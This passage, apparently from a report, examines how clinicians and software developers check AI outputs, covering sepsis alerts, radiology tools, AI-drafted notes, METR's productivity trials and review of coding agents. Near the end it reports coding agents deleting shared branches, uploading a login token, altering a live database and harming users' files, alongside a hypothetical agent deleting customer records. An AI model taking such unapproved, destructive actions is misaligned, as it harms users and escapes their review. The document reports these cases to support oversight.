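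Losing this work without noticing is a hazard, but what happens when staff stop doing it mostly has to be inferred. Duke's earlier pop-up system had no nurse to screen its alerts, and clinicians dismissed most of them, though the system also used a cruder model. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a Nevada hospital where a charge nurse, responding to a sepsis flag, told bedside nurse Adam Hart to start treating an elderly woman at once. No one was assigned to question the alert first, so that job fell to whoever was at the bedside. Mark Sendak, a leader of the Duke project, told WIRED that such projects "will fail" unless hospitals invest in recognising repair work.

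### A passing cost?

All this work may be needed only while a tool is new. Once physicians learn who is calling and developers fix the interface, the tool may run by itself after a year or two. Some evidence from Duke supports this view. Relations between nurses and physicians improved within months, and one physician said that both sides had become more comfortable with the questions and answers. Dropping the calls about patients already under treatment also removed some of the work for good.

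The later history of Sepsis Watch fits this view less well. After the pilot ended in June 2019, the tool spread to the emergency departments of all three Duke hospitals, and Duke Health's *Duke's Augmented Intelligence System Helps Prevent Sepsis in the ED* still describes rapid response staff conferring with physicians about each alert. A second version launched at Duke Regional Hospital in June 2024 and sent 614 pages in its first 60 days, about ten a day. In 2026, more than seven years after the original launch, Baskin still describes the nurses' chart review in the present tense. The awkward introductions have probably faded, but the checking seems to have become a permanent part of the job.

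These tools often raise false alarms, which staff have to deal with. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested the second version of the sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of health records software, on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. It found that most alerts were still likely to be false and that the alert burden was high. It advised hospitals to set up workflows for managing false positives, which means assigning someone to do that work. A much more accurate model would reduce this work, but staff would still have other tasks, such as chasing a late antibiotic or darkening a room in a Thai clinic.

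Staff also have to repeat some of the work of introducing a tool at each new site. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke's model on emergency department data from another health system, Summa Health. That kind of test can show whether the predictions are accurate elsewhere, but not whether Summa's nurses know which physician to call, or when. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Impact Report Volume 26* (2026), Duke is still adapting workflows hospital by hospital for a newer set of alerts about deteriorating patients, which sends about 12 notifications a day at the main hospital. Staff also leave. Sarro, who helped work out how to make the calls, had moved to a different health system by the time WIRED interviewed her.

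## When do clinicians check an AI output, and when do they ignore it?

At Duke, nurses looked into the sepsis software's alerts before a physician heard about them. Often no one checks the output first, and the clinician who receives it has to decide how much to rely on it, usually within minutes and without knowing how the software produced it.

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied how radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, decide whether to check or ignore an AI output. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours in three departments of a large US teaching hospital, where they watched 40 radiologists work and documented over 1,000 diagnoses. Chest radiologists looked for lung cancer and breast radiologists for breast cancer. Paediatric radiologists estimated "bone age",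 a measure of skeletal maturity that helps doctors decide whether to prescribe a child growth hormone. Each department had its own AI tool. All three tools had strong published results, but none gave reasons for its outputs.

### Three radiology departments

In every department that Lebovitz and colleagues studied, radiologists formed their own judgement before they looked at the AI result. Regulatory guidelines prescribed this order for the two cancer tools. In most of the observed cases, the AI result differed from the radiologist's judgement.

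The chest radiologists investigated when the tool's output differed from their own reading. A CT scan is a stack of cross-sections, so when the tool circled a spot that a radiologist hadn't noted, they could scroll through the neighbouring slices. A spot that continues from slice to slice is probably a blood vessel, while one that stops abruptly may be a nodule. They also changed the contrast and compared the scan with older ones. Dr. T received three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. When the tool failed one afternoon, Dr. V messaged and phoned a technician for the missing result, and reluctantly wrote her report without it.

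The breast radiologists mostly glanced at the tool's marks and dismissed them. Each radiologist evaluated more than 100 patients a day, at under three minutes per case, and years of seeing marks on harmless tissue had convinced them that the tool added little. They also disregarded it when it left a suspicious area unmarked. One explained that she couldn't cancel a biopsy just because the software hadn't marked anything. The tool can hardly change a decision if its extra marks nearly always turn out to be harmless and a missing mark can't cancel a biopsy.

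To assess bone age, radiologists compare a single X-ray of the hand with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age. The tool gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", which is more precise than the textbook allows. Dr. D estimated one boy's bone age at between 8 and 9, while the tool estimated close to 10. She compared the same X-ray with the same book again, found nothing new, and kept her estimate.

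All three tools were about equally opaque, meaning that users couldn't see the reasoning behind a result, so opacity doesn't explain the difference between the departments. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that it mattered whether the tool reduced the radiologists' doubts, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could consult. There were only three departments and they differed in all of these factors, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. But the chest radiologists were also under pressure to work fast, which suggests that having something to check the result against was at least as important as having time.

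An explanation of the tool's estimates might have helped the paediatric radiologists. They wondered whether the tool relied on the wrist bones, and might have disagreed with it if it did. Software was available to highlight the parts of an X-ray that the tool's algorithm used for each estimate, but the hospital hadn't installed it.

It isn't clear whether the chest radiologists' extra effort led to better diagnoses, because the researchers had no long-term results for the patients. One breast case suggests that ignoring a tool can lead to an unnecessary recall. A radiologist called a woman back because of a spot the tool hadn't marked, and a colleague judged the spot benign on the new images.

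Lebovitz and colleagues argue that "human in the loop" arrangements without real engagement are close to automation. This is true of radiologists who accept results without thinking about them, but those who ignore the results work much as they would without the tool.

### When the AI reads first

In *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices*, Galsgaard and Buch studied two Danish hospitals where AI had taken over part of the image reading. Their fieldwork in 2022 and 2023 included 14 participants, 20 shadowing sessions and 24 interviews.

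At one hospital, radiographers, whose job is to take good images and not to diagnose, sent knee X-rays to a tool that graded osteoarthritis within 25 seconds. They then told the patient the result, and booked a further scan if the tool had found no osteoarthritis. On the first day, the tool found osteoarthritis in a knee, but the experienced radiographer supervising the launch disagreed. A senior radiologist sided with the supervisor, who sent the patient for the scan, against the protocol. The project team considered having someone verify every result, but decided against it because it would cancel the savings. They agreed not to draw attention to the error.

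One radiographer, whom Galsgaard and Buch call Alfa, has started taking "an extra look at the X-rays" and comparing them with the tool's written justification. When Alfa strongly disagrees with the tool, a senior colleague is asked. This informal check has slowed the work, and it probably catches only gross errors, since Alfa's training is in taking images.

The other hospital used AI in breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram without knowing what the other concluded. For low-risk cases, the hospital replaced the first radiologist with AI. The screen shows who read the images first, so a second reader who sees the label "AI" knows the case is supposed to be low-risk. A radiologist called Theta reported zooming in on the tool's marks to look for mistakes there, instead of reading the whole image with an open mind. Theta also recalled more patients when the tool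 gave a middling risk score, even without seeing anything suspicious, yet found it easy to overrule a low score. Both responses to the score lead to more recalls, which is understandable in someone who fears missing a cancer.

In the same department, two radiologists overlooked a tumour that the tool had flagged. The woman came back for examination only because they had noticed something else in the same breast. Eta, the radiologist who then found the tumour, now rechecks the tool's flags and spends much longer on each image. Tau, who has more than 30 years of screening experience, often ignores the tool because it slows the work down.

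RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) reports on an editorial by Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol calling for a clear division of tasks between AI and radiologists. Rajpurkar describes the field as "stuck between distrust and dependence". The Danish hospital had divided the tasks, at least for low-risk cases, but the AI still influenced the human reading. Hiding the first reader's name might restore some independence to the human reading.

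How much attention an output deserves also depends on who receives it. For *Towards Clinically Useful AI*, Zając, Andersen and colleagues (2025) spent 67 hours with 18 radiologists and 4 radiographers at nine sites, four in Denmark and five in Kenya. They were studying chest X-ray work to design a new tool, so they saw little AI in use. Thirteen of the radiologists had some experience with AI, but only one participant used it daily. The only radiologist at a small Kenyan hospital wanted AI as a second opinion because there was no colleague in the building to ask. A Danish specialist who reads X-rays taken after operations found software that detects collapsed lungs of little use, because specialists easily see them.

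### Sepsis alerts

According to Scientific American, a charge nurse told Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, to start treating a flagged patient. The sepsis protocol called for intravenous fluids, but Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter and refused to give them. Her kidneys were failing to keep up, and he feared the fluid would end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction because of the alert. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

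This is Hart's account, and the hospital declined to comment on the case. The alert may well have been right that the woman had sepsis. Hart objected to the treatment the protocol prescribed in response, so he set the protocol aside for one patient after examining her. Selective non-use is riskier when staff get so many alerts that they stop examining some of the patients.

The best-known source of such alerts is the sepsis model from Epic, the health records supplier. According to the review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, an outside evaluation of the first version across 38,455 hospital stays found that the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. At that detection rate, a nurse who takes the absence of an alert as reassurance will be wrong about many septic patients. Sepsis alerts vary too much in accuracy for any general rule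 about trusting them to work. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) cite emergency department studies in which 5.8% to 54% of alerts were correct.

Epic told Scientific American that studies in clinical settings had found improved outcomes with its model, and that it had since released a second version, which it claims performs better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, an outside evaluation, supports the claim about the second version, which beat the first on every measure at all four health systems. The evaluation didn't examine whether patients did better. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

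How often the second version is right depends on whether one counts patients or alerts. The evaluation set the threshold so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. Of the patients whose score ever crossed that threshold, between 13% and 26% developed sepsis. But the software calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can cross the threshold many times. If every score above the threshold triggered an alert, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces their number but doesn't make them more accurate. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar gap in 31,951 hospital stays, with 14.5% correct by patient and 4% by prediction. A manager who reads the figure for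 patients and a nurse who receives the repeated alerts can therefore reasonably form very different opinions of the software.

An alert that is usually wrong can still be worth checking. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, about 2% of the patients in the analysis developed sepsis, compared with 20% of those the model flagged, so flagged patients were roughly ten times as likely to develop it as patients overall. At the University of Michigan, the rate was only about three times as high among flagged patients, 13% compared with about 4% overall. A nurse who moved from Cleveland to Michigan would have reason to give the alerts less weight.

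Some evidence suggests that checking alerts quickly helps. The *Systems Bioengineering* review describes a study of TREWS, a different sepsis system, at five hospitals where 6,877 patients met the criteria for sepsis. When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment. But the clinicians chose which alerts to confirm quickly, and those patients may have been more likely to survive anyway.

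Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires staff to evaluate each one, which takes nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk.

At UC Davis Health, nurses had doubts about BioButton, a chest sensor whose alerts flagged changes in vital signs without giving specifics. According to the nurse Melissa Beebe, the hospital promoted it as a way to detect strokes early, although the signs it measured change late in a stroke. After a pilot of about a year, the hospital decided not to adopt it because the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

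### Notes drafted by AI

Clinicians are better placed to check an AI-written note than a risk score, because the note describes a meeting they attended. Kupferschmidt, O'Doherty and Skorburg (2025), in *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice*, interviewed 20 clinicians at KidsAbility, a children's rehabilitation centre in Ontario, Canada. Ten had taken part in a pilot, trying Microsoft's Copilot for three weeks and then, for three more, a small model trained on the centre's past notes. Therapists typed in their "scratch notes", jotted down as memory aids, and the tool turned these into a formal note with standard headings, without listening to the session itself.

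The therapists found errors that a reader who hadn't been there could easily have missed. One had written that a child was anxious, and the draft said that the child had anxiety, which reads like a diagnosis. Another found that the drafts reported things she had only been told as if she had observed them, and that both models dropped her recommendations. Larger models would probably make fewer such errors, but rarer errors are easier to miss. Interviews can only reveal the errors that the therapists caught, so finding the rest would require comparing the signed notes with recordings of the sessions.

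One therapist estimated that she wrote the note herself 50 to 75% of the time. She did this especially when she was flustered and lacked the energy to fix another AI draft, although the tool should have been most useful then.

Other clinicians changed what they gave the tool. Therapists who usually relied on memory wrote an extra, tidier set of notes for the model. Some feared that it would invent things if they gave it too little, so they typed something close to a finished note and had the model format it, which often took up any time they might have saved. Doctors who use ambient scribes could be similarly tempted to say an examination finding aloud just so the software includes it in the note, whether or not the patient needs to hear it.

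Studies of AI scribes have found time savings ranging from negligible to 22 minutes a day, according to Scientific American. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, questioned the return on saving six minutes a day. For a doctor who writes a hypothetical 20 notes a day, 18 more seconds of checking per note would use up those six minutes.

### Reasoned refusal or habit?

A refusal is reasoned if different facts about the case could have changed it. Hart refused because of the catheter, and would presumably have given the fluids to a patient with healthy kidneys. One breast radiologist dismissed a mark because she had seen the same mass in an image from a couple of years earlier. Her dismissal was reasoned, even though such a check takes only seconds. Dismissing every mark without looking is not reasoned, because even a mark on a tumour would be dismissed.

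Ignoring an AI output can be a sensible habit. At one of the Kenyan hospitals that Zając and colleagues visited, the system marked every X-ray as urgent, so the radiologists ignored the urgency label. Such a habit becomes dangerous if the output later improves. When the four US health systems switched to the second version of Epic's sepsis model, they changed nothing else in the workflow. The share of flagged patients who developed sepsis rose from 7–14% to 13–26%. A nurse who had learned to dismiss the old alerts might well have kept dismissing the better ones.

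Ordinary records would rarely show whether clinicians checked or ignored an AI result for a reason or out of habit. All the radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues watched opened the AI results, so a usage log would have made the three departments look alike. Time spent is also a poor guide, because a quick decision can still be a reasoned one. One chest radiologist needed only moments to recognise two marks as bits of bone. A more useful log would save the radiologist's first conclusion before showing the AI result, then record which older images they opened and whether they changed their mind. Radiologists who almost never changed their minds might be neglecting a good tool or rightly disregarding a poor one. The hospital would need the patients' later diagnoses to find out which.

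A hospital could compare each AI-drafted note with the signed version, but the edits wouldn't reliably show whether the clinician checked the draft for accuracy. One KidsAbility therapist edited everything back into her usual format, so heavy edits may mean only that the clinician disliked the style. A note signed unchanged may be accurate or unread, or the clinician may have written most of it before the model did anything.

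Hospitals could also ask clinicians to explain why they overrule an AI result, which Lebovitz and colleagues suggest might motivate them to examine it. INSEAD Knowledge's *Unravelling the Deep Tensions of Human-AI Collaboration*, which appears to draw on Galsgaard's research, describes a radiology department that encouraged clinicians to annotate their disagreements with the AI and discuss the patterns. The article doesn't report whether diagnoses improved. A written reason that mentions a dialysis catheter is good evidence that someone looked at the patient, but a menu option such as "not clinically appropriate" is much weaker evidence because a hurried nurse can choose it every time. A record of disagreements would also leave out every knee X-ray on which Alfa checked the tool's grade and agreed with it.

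## Are software developers as much faster with AI as they believe?

A clinician who uses an AI scribe can see how long a note took, but not how long it would have taken without the scribe. Software developers have the same problem when they judge their own speed with AI. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial to compare how long developers took with and without AI. AI slowed down the developers who took part, although they believed it had saved them time.

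That result applies to the tools of early 2025. Developers are very probably faster with AI now, but the speedup has become hard to measure because many of them no longer want to work without AI.

### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The developers had an average of five years' experience with their projects, which averaged about 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

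Each developer listed real tasks that their project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent (a program that can search files, edit them and run commands), together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

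Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, and both counts can rise without anyone getting more done. METR avoided this by fixing the tasks before the coin flip. The developers reported how long they worked on each task before another developer reviewed it and how long they then spent on the changes the reviewer wanted. METR added the two figures and compared the average totals with and without AI. The AI tasks took 34% longer in the raw data, but by the developers' forecasts they were also slightly harder. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that AI increased the time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

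Before the study, the developers expected a task that takes 100 minutes without AI to take 76 minutes with it. Afterward, they thought such a task had taken about 80 minutes, but the estimate from their time records is 119. Economists predicted 61 minutes and machine learning specialists 62, which were even further off than the developers' forecast.

The developers timed themselves but still badly misjudged how AI affected their speed. Nobody did the same task twice, so no developer could tell from the records how much time AI had saved or added. The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take long, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. Hollnagel expected people who do the work themselves to notice quickly when it departs from what they imagined, but these developers used the tools for weeks and barely changed their minds.

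The evidence that developers overestimated AI's benefit is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. With only 16 developers, the confidence interval for the slowdown nearly reaches zero. But even if AI added only 2% to the time, developers who thought it had saved 20% would be wrong by 22 percentage points.

### Where the time went

The developers recorded their screens, and METR labelled 143 hours of the recordings by hand, in steps of about ten seconds. It then discarded recordings that were badly broken, showed forbidden AI use, or differed in length from the developer's reported time by more than 20%. This left 84 hours, covering 74 tasks.

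On AI tasks, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent more time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output, and their screens were idle somewhat more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time, or roughly 11 minutes of a 119-minute task, and waiting took about 4%, or roughly 5 minutes.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, so they rejected much of the code they reviewed. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and wrote the solution by hand. More than half of the developers (56%) said they often had to make major changes to the code they accepted.

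METR examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five. The developers knew their projects so well that they had less to gain from help. They also relied on unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked, such as why an odd line of code had to stay for compatibility with older versions. The projects were large and complex, and the AI's output was unreliable. Finally, the developers overestimated how much AI sped them up. Using it was optional, so a developer who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped.

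The slowdown was greater on familiar kinds of task. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a developer saves or shares code) thought AI had saved three hours on them. This is another self-estimate, but it is consistent with that difference.

The evidence counted against six explanations, including cheating and unfamiliarity with the editor, and was unclear on ten others. One of those ten is that the developers used AI because it made the work easier, which would be a good reason to use it even though it took longer. Some found the work less tiring with AI, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. METR calls the whole analysis speculative because there were too few tasks to divide up in so many ways.

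### Does AI usually feel faster than it is?

*One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites research by Ziegler and colleagues on users of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. How productive these users felt depended most strongly on how often they accepted its suggestions. Developers might therefore overestimate how much faster AI makes them, because accepting a suggestion is a clear moment of progress and the time spent correcting it later is easier to forget.

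Developers can also underestimate how much AI speeds them up. In an earlier trial of Copilot, freelancers wrote a simple web server 56% faster with the tool but estimated their gain at about 35%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). That task was small and self-contained, very different from maintaining a ten-year-old project. Still, because developers can err either way, subtracting a standard amount from their estimates won't reliably correct them.

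Wittig (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study used five. The results were often positive, but more so when developers reported their impressions than when researchers used objective measures.

### Assisting and automating

Whether AI saves time may also depend on how much of the job people give it. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues hired 48 freelancers to do 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, with three people on each task. They recorded the freelancers' screens, mouse clicks and keystrokes, and let them use any software they liked.

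About a quarter of the freelancers used AI. Those who used it for particular steps, such as suggesting logo ideas, worked 24.3% faster than people without AI, while those who used it to automate the entire task worked 17.7% slower. Freelancers who used AI for particular steps worked in much the same way as people without it, but those who automated the task switched from making things to reviewing and debugging the AI's output.

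These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. About 12 of the 48 people used AI, and three quarters of those used it to assist, so the 17.7% seems to rest on about three people who automated. The freelancers also chose how to use AI. Wang and colleagues suggest that less skilled people were more likely to hand over the entire task, and those people might have been slow anyway.

The study also predates the agents of 2026. Its plausible lesson is that automation saves time only if checking and correcting the result takes less time than doing the work. A more reliable agent can therefore change whether developers are faster with AI, even if they work the same way.

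### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks under much the same design, but for $50 an hour. In February, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data had become unreliable for measuring the effect of AI.

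METR's (2026) estimates do point towards a speedup. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals are consistent with no effect, but METR's main worry was about which developers and tasks had dropped out of the trial.

Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. They are probably the ones who expect the most from it, so their absence makes the average speedup look too small. The lower pay probably made this worse, since $50 compensated developers less for working without AI.

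Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One, describing work that would take 20 hours by hand, said, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours".

Developers' choice of which tasks to submit can badly distort a trial's result. Suppose one task takes 2 hours by hand and 1 hour 50 minutes with AI, and another takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI cuts the total time by 83%, but if the developer submits only the first task, the measured saving is 8%.

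Developers left other tasks unfinished after the coin flip. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the no-AI tasks. If they abandoned the tasks that were turning out slowest, the finished ones would make work without AI look faster than it was, and the benefit of AI would again look too small.

Agents that work in parallel made the time records unreliable in a less predictable way. A developer might start an agent on one task and work on something unrelated until it finished. Counting the full wait makes the AI task look slower than it was, while leaving out both the wait and the minutes spent checking on the agent and switching back makes it look faster.

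Differences in quality could also make the estimate too high or too low. Some developers said the finished work differed depending on whether they had used AI, for instance in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. Comparing only times leaves out part of the benefit if they wrote more tests with AI, and leaves out a drawback if the code was worse.

METR thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound on the real speedup, and believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. But it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change, and nobody can tell from the missing tasks how much larger the true speedup is. A manager would be wrong to cite the 19% slowdown as a fact about today's tools or the second trial as proof of a large speedup.

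### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value they produced were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

The speedup from AI can differ from the gain in the value of people's work, because people choose different tasks once AI makes some of them faster. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. Building it by hand would have taken much longer, but the dashboard isn't very important to the project, and without AI the researcher might never have built it. *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR's companion piece from May, therefore separates the speedup on tasks people would have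 done anyway, the speedup on the tasks they do now, and the change in the value of their work.

Even on unchanged tasks, faster coding doesn't speed up the rest of the job. In a July note on AI researchers, METR (2026) models the total gain, U, as:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here β is the share of time spent coding before AI, and g is how many times faster coding has become. σ measures how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as design or discussion. The formula assumes that people divide their time in the best possible way.

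Suppose a developer used to spend half their time coding and now codes three times as fast. If extra code is useless without a matching amount of other work (σ = 0), they get 1.5 times as much done overall. What used to take an eight-hour day now takes 5 hours 20 minutes, because the four hours of coding shrink to 1 hour 20 minutes but the other four hours remain. If extra code can partly make up for other work (σ = 2), they get twice as much done. A developer could therefore be right about coding three times as fast and still greatly overestimate how much more they will get done in a month.

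There are good reasons to doubt the survey answers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public work by only two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

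Respondents also estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR was measuring a slowdown at about that time, though in a different group of people. As far as METR knows, its 2025 trial is the only study to have compared a survey with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure. The best evidence on how much developers overestimate their speed therefore comes from 16 people using tools that are now well over a year old.

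### What changed by autumn 2026

The tools have improved a great deal since the first trial. In April 2026, METR published early results from the MirrorCode benchmark, in which AI agents completed some weeks-long coding tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models were still improving quickly at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure.

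METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which nobody had to give up AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model. METR randomly gave them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 users did in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because everyone worked on the same task, nobody could keep the tasks that best suited AI out of the experiment. But METR compared two models, so the result can't show how much faster either group was than people without AI.

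AI companies now publish their own figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, which may produce much more or much less than a person does in eight hours. OpenAI cautions that amounts of code and numbers of experiments are easy to measure but hard to interpret.

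According to the same report, people had still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks over the preceding six months that would take a person four to eight hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that by November agents at OpenAI were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. A researcher who mostly monitors training runs and a colleague who writes that code could both be right even if they gave very different answers about how much AI helps.

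METR spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic. According to Lorica's (2026) summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The assessment is good evidence that AI speeds up some organisations, but it doesn't measure how much faster a given developer finishes a task or show what an ordinary software company can expect.

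### Deadlines and time for checking

A schedule is a form of work-as-imagined, and managers often base it on what developers say about their speed. If the managers of the 2025 developers had planned around the 24% forecast, they would have set aside 76 hours for work that took 119. A job planned for ten days would have taken nearly sixteen. Teams can also err in the other direction: a team that plans as if AI were no help will turn down work it could have done.

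When a job runs late, developers can easily recover time by checking less, because checking comes near the end and a shorter check leaves no visible gap in the product. Three quarters of the 2025 developers still said they read every line of AI-generated code, but they were working on their own projects, for hourly pay, under demanding reviewers. Developers in other conditions may check an agent's work differently before accepting it, but any careful method is hard to follow when the schedule leaves no time for checking.

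Much of the checking also falls to somebody else. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from about 700 companies up to March 2026 to compare those that adopted AI tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. After companies adopted agents, their developers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. The number of finished tasks didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

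Chen and Stratton trace the difference to a bottleneck in code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. If a team gets 23% more changes to review, and each review takes a hypothetical 20% longer, its reviewers need 48% more time. But a manager who assumes AI frees up everyone's time might give those reviewers more work of their own.

A developer who finishes a job in half the time can truthfully report being faster, even if a colleague then has to spend an extra hour on the code. The developer's estimate won't include that hour, however careful it is. The extra hour is much easier to record than the time the job would have taken without AI, so a team can plan review time from recorded hours even if it never finds out exactly how much faster its developers are.

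## What do developers check before they accept an AI agent's work?

How much review time a team needs depends on what its developers check. They can check the code an agent writes and the actions it takes while working, such as running a command, reading a file, installing a package or contacting a website. Agents often pause to ask for permission before such an action, and the developer, usually in the middle of something else, has to decide whether to allow it.

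Developers can inspect the code after the agent has finished. Most tools show them a diff, a display of exactly which lines changed, and they can discard the result if they don't like it. But some of the agent's actions may not appear in the diff. Suppose an agent has to correct a date format and, while looking for the cause, opens a file of passwords and deletes a folder of customer records. The diff shows only the corrected line, so a reviewer can't tell from it that the agent opened the password file or deleted the folder.

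Anthropic keeps a log of such incidents among its own staff and gave examples in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 article about its coding agent, Claude Code. An agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database.

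*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents harming users' files, found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. It attributes 80 of these to users who had switched on automatic approval. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the request showed the command but not what it would do to the files. One such command runs a setup script, which looks routine, but even a user who read the request carefully wouldn't know what they were approving unless they also opened the script.

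### Reading the code or running it

For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 about how they check the agents' work. To review an agent's code, 63% compared it with the requirements, 56% inspected the diff and 53% tried to understand the approach behind the changes. Fewer relied on automated tests (38%), another developer (21%) or another AI tool (12%).

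Most of this checking therefore depends on one person's reading, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the amount of code agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

Scientists who write code for their research check even less formally. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 written accounts from 2025. In each, a researcher described one task and how they had judged the AI's output. Researchers mentioned running the code in 52.8% of the accounts, automated tests in 3% and review by another person in 2%. These are minimum figures, since researchers may have made checks they didn't mention.

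Running a script will reveal a crash, but a script that averages the wrong column can run without an error. Scientists are badly placed to notice such mistakes because they often write code to find out something they don't already know. O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable link between how researchers had checked the output and how confident they were in their ability to evaluate it. Their confidence was associated with how much they trusted the tool and themselves.

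A program that seems to work can still be wrong. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 76 people, mostly recruited from university classes, 25 minutes for a programming task with several parts. The 62 who used AI ran their code more often than the 14 who didn't, and spent less of their effort reading. They often pasted in the AI's code, ran it, and moved on if it seemed to work. Of the 62, 32 finished every part of the task, but only 10 got every part right.

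Twenty-two people finished with at least one mistake, even though they had been running their code throughout. This isn't an argument for working without AI, because none of the 14 people without it got everything right. The comparison also isn't fair, because the researchers put people who rarely used AI in the group without it.

In the same experiment, the researchers saw a sequence they call "trust but verify". Participants let the AI write something first, then worked on the design and decided what to keep. They sometimes doubted the wrong thing. One searched the web to check a link from ChatGPT that was correct. Another, whose AI-generated code had failed, spent three minutes checking whether the laptop was broken.

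### Reviewing the hundredth change

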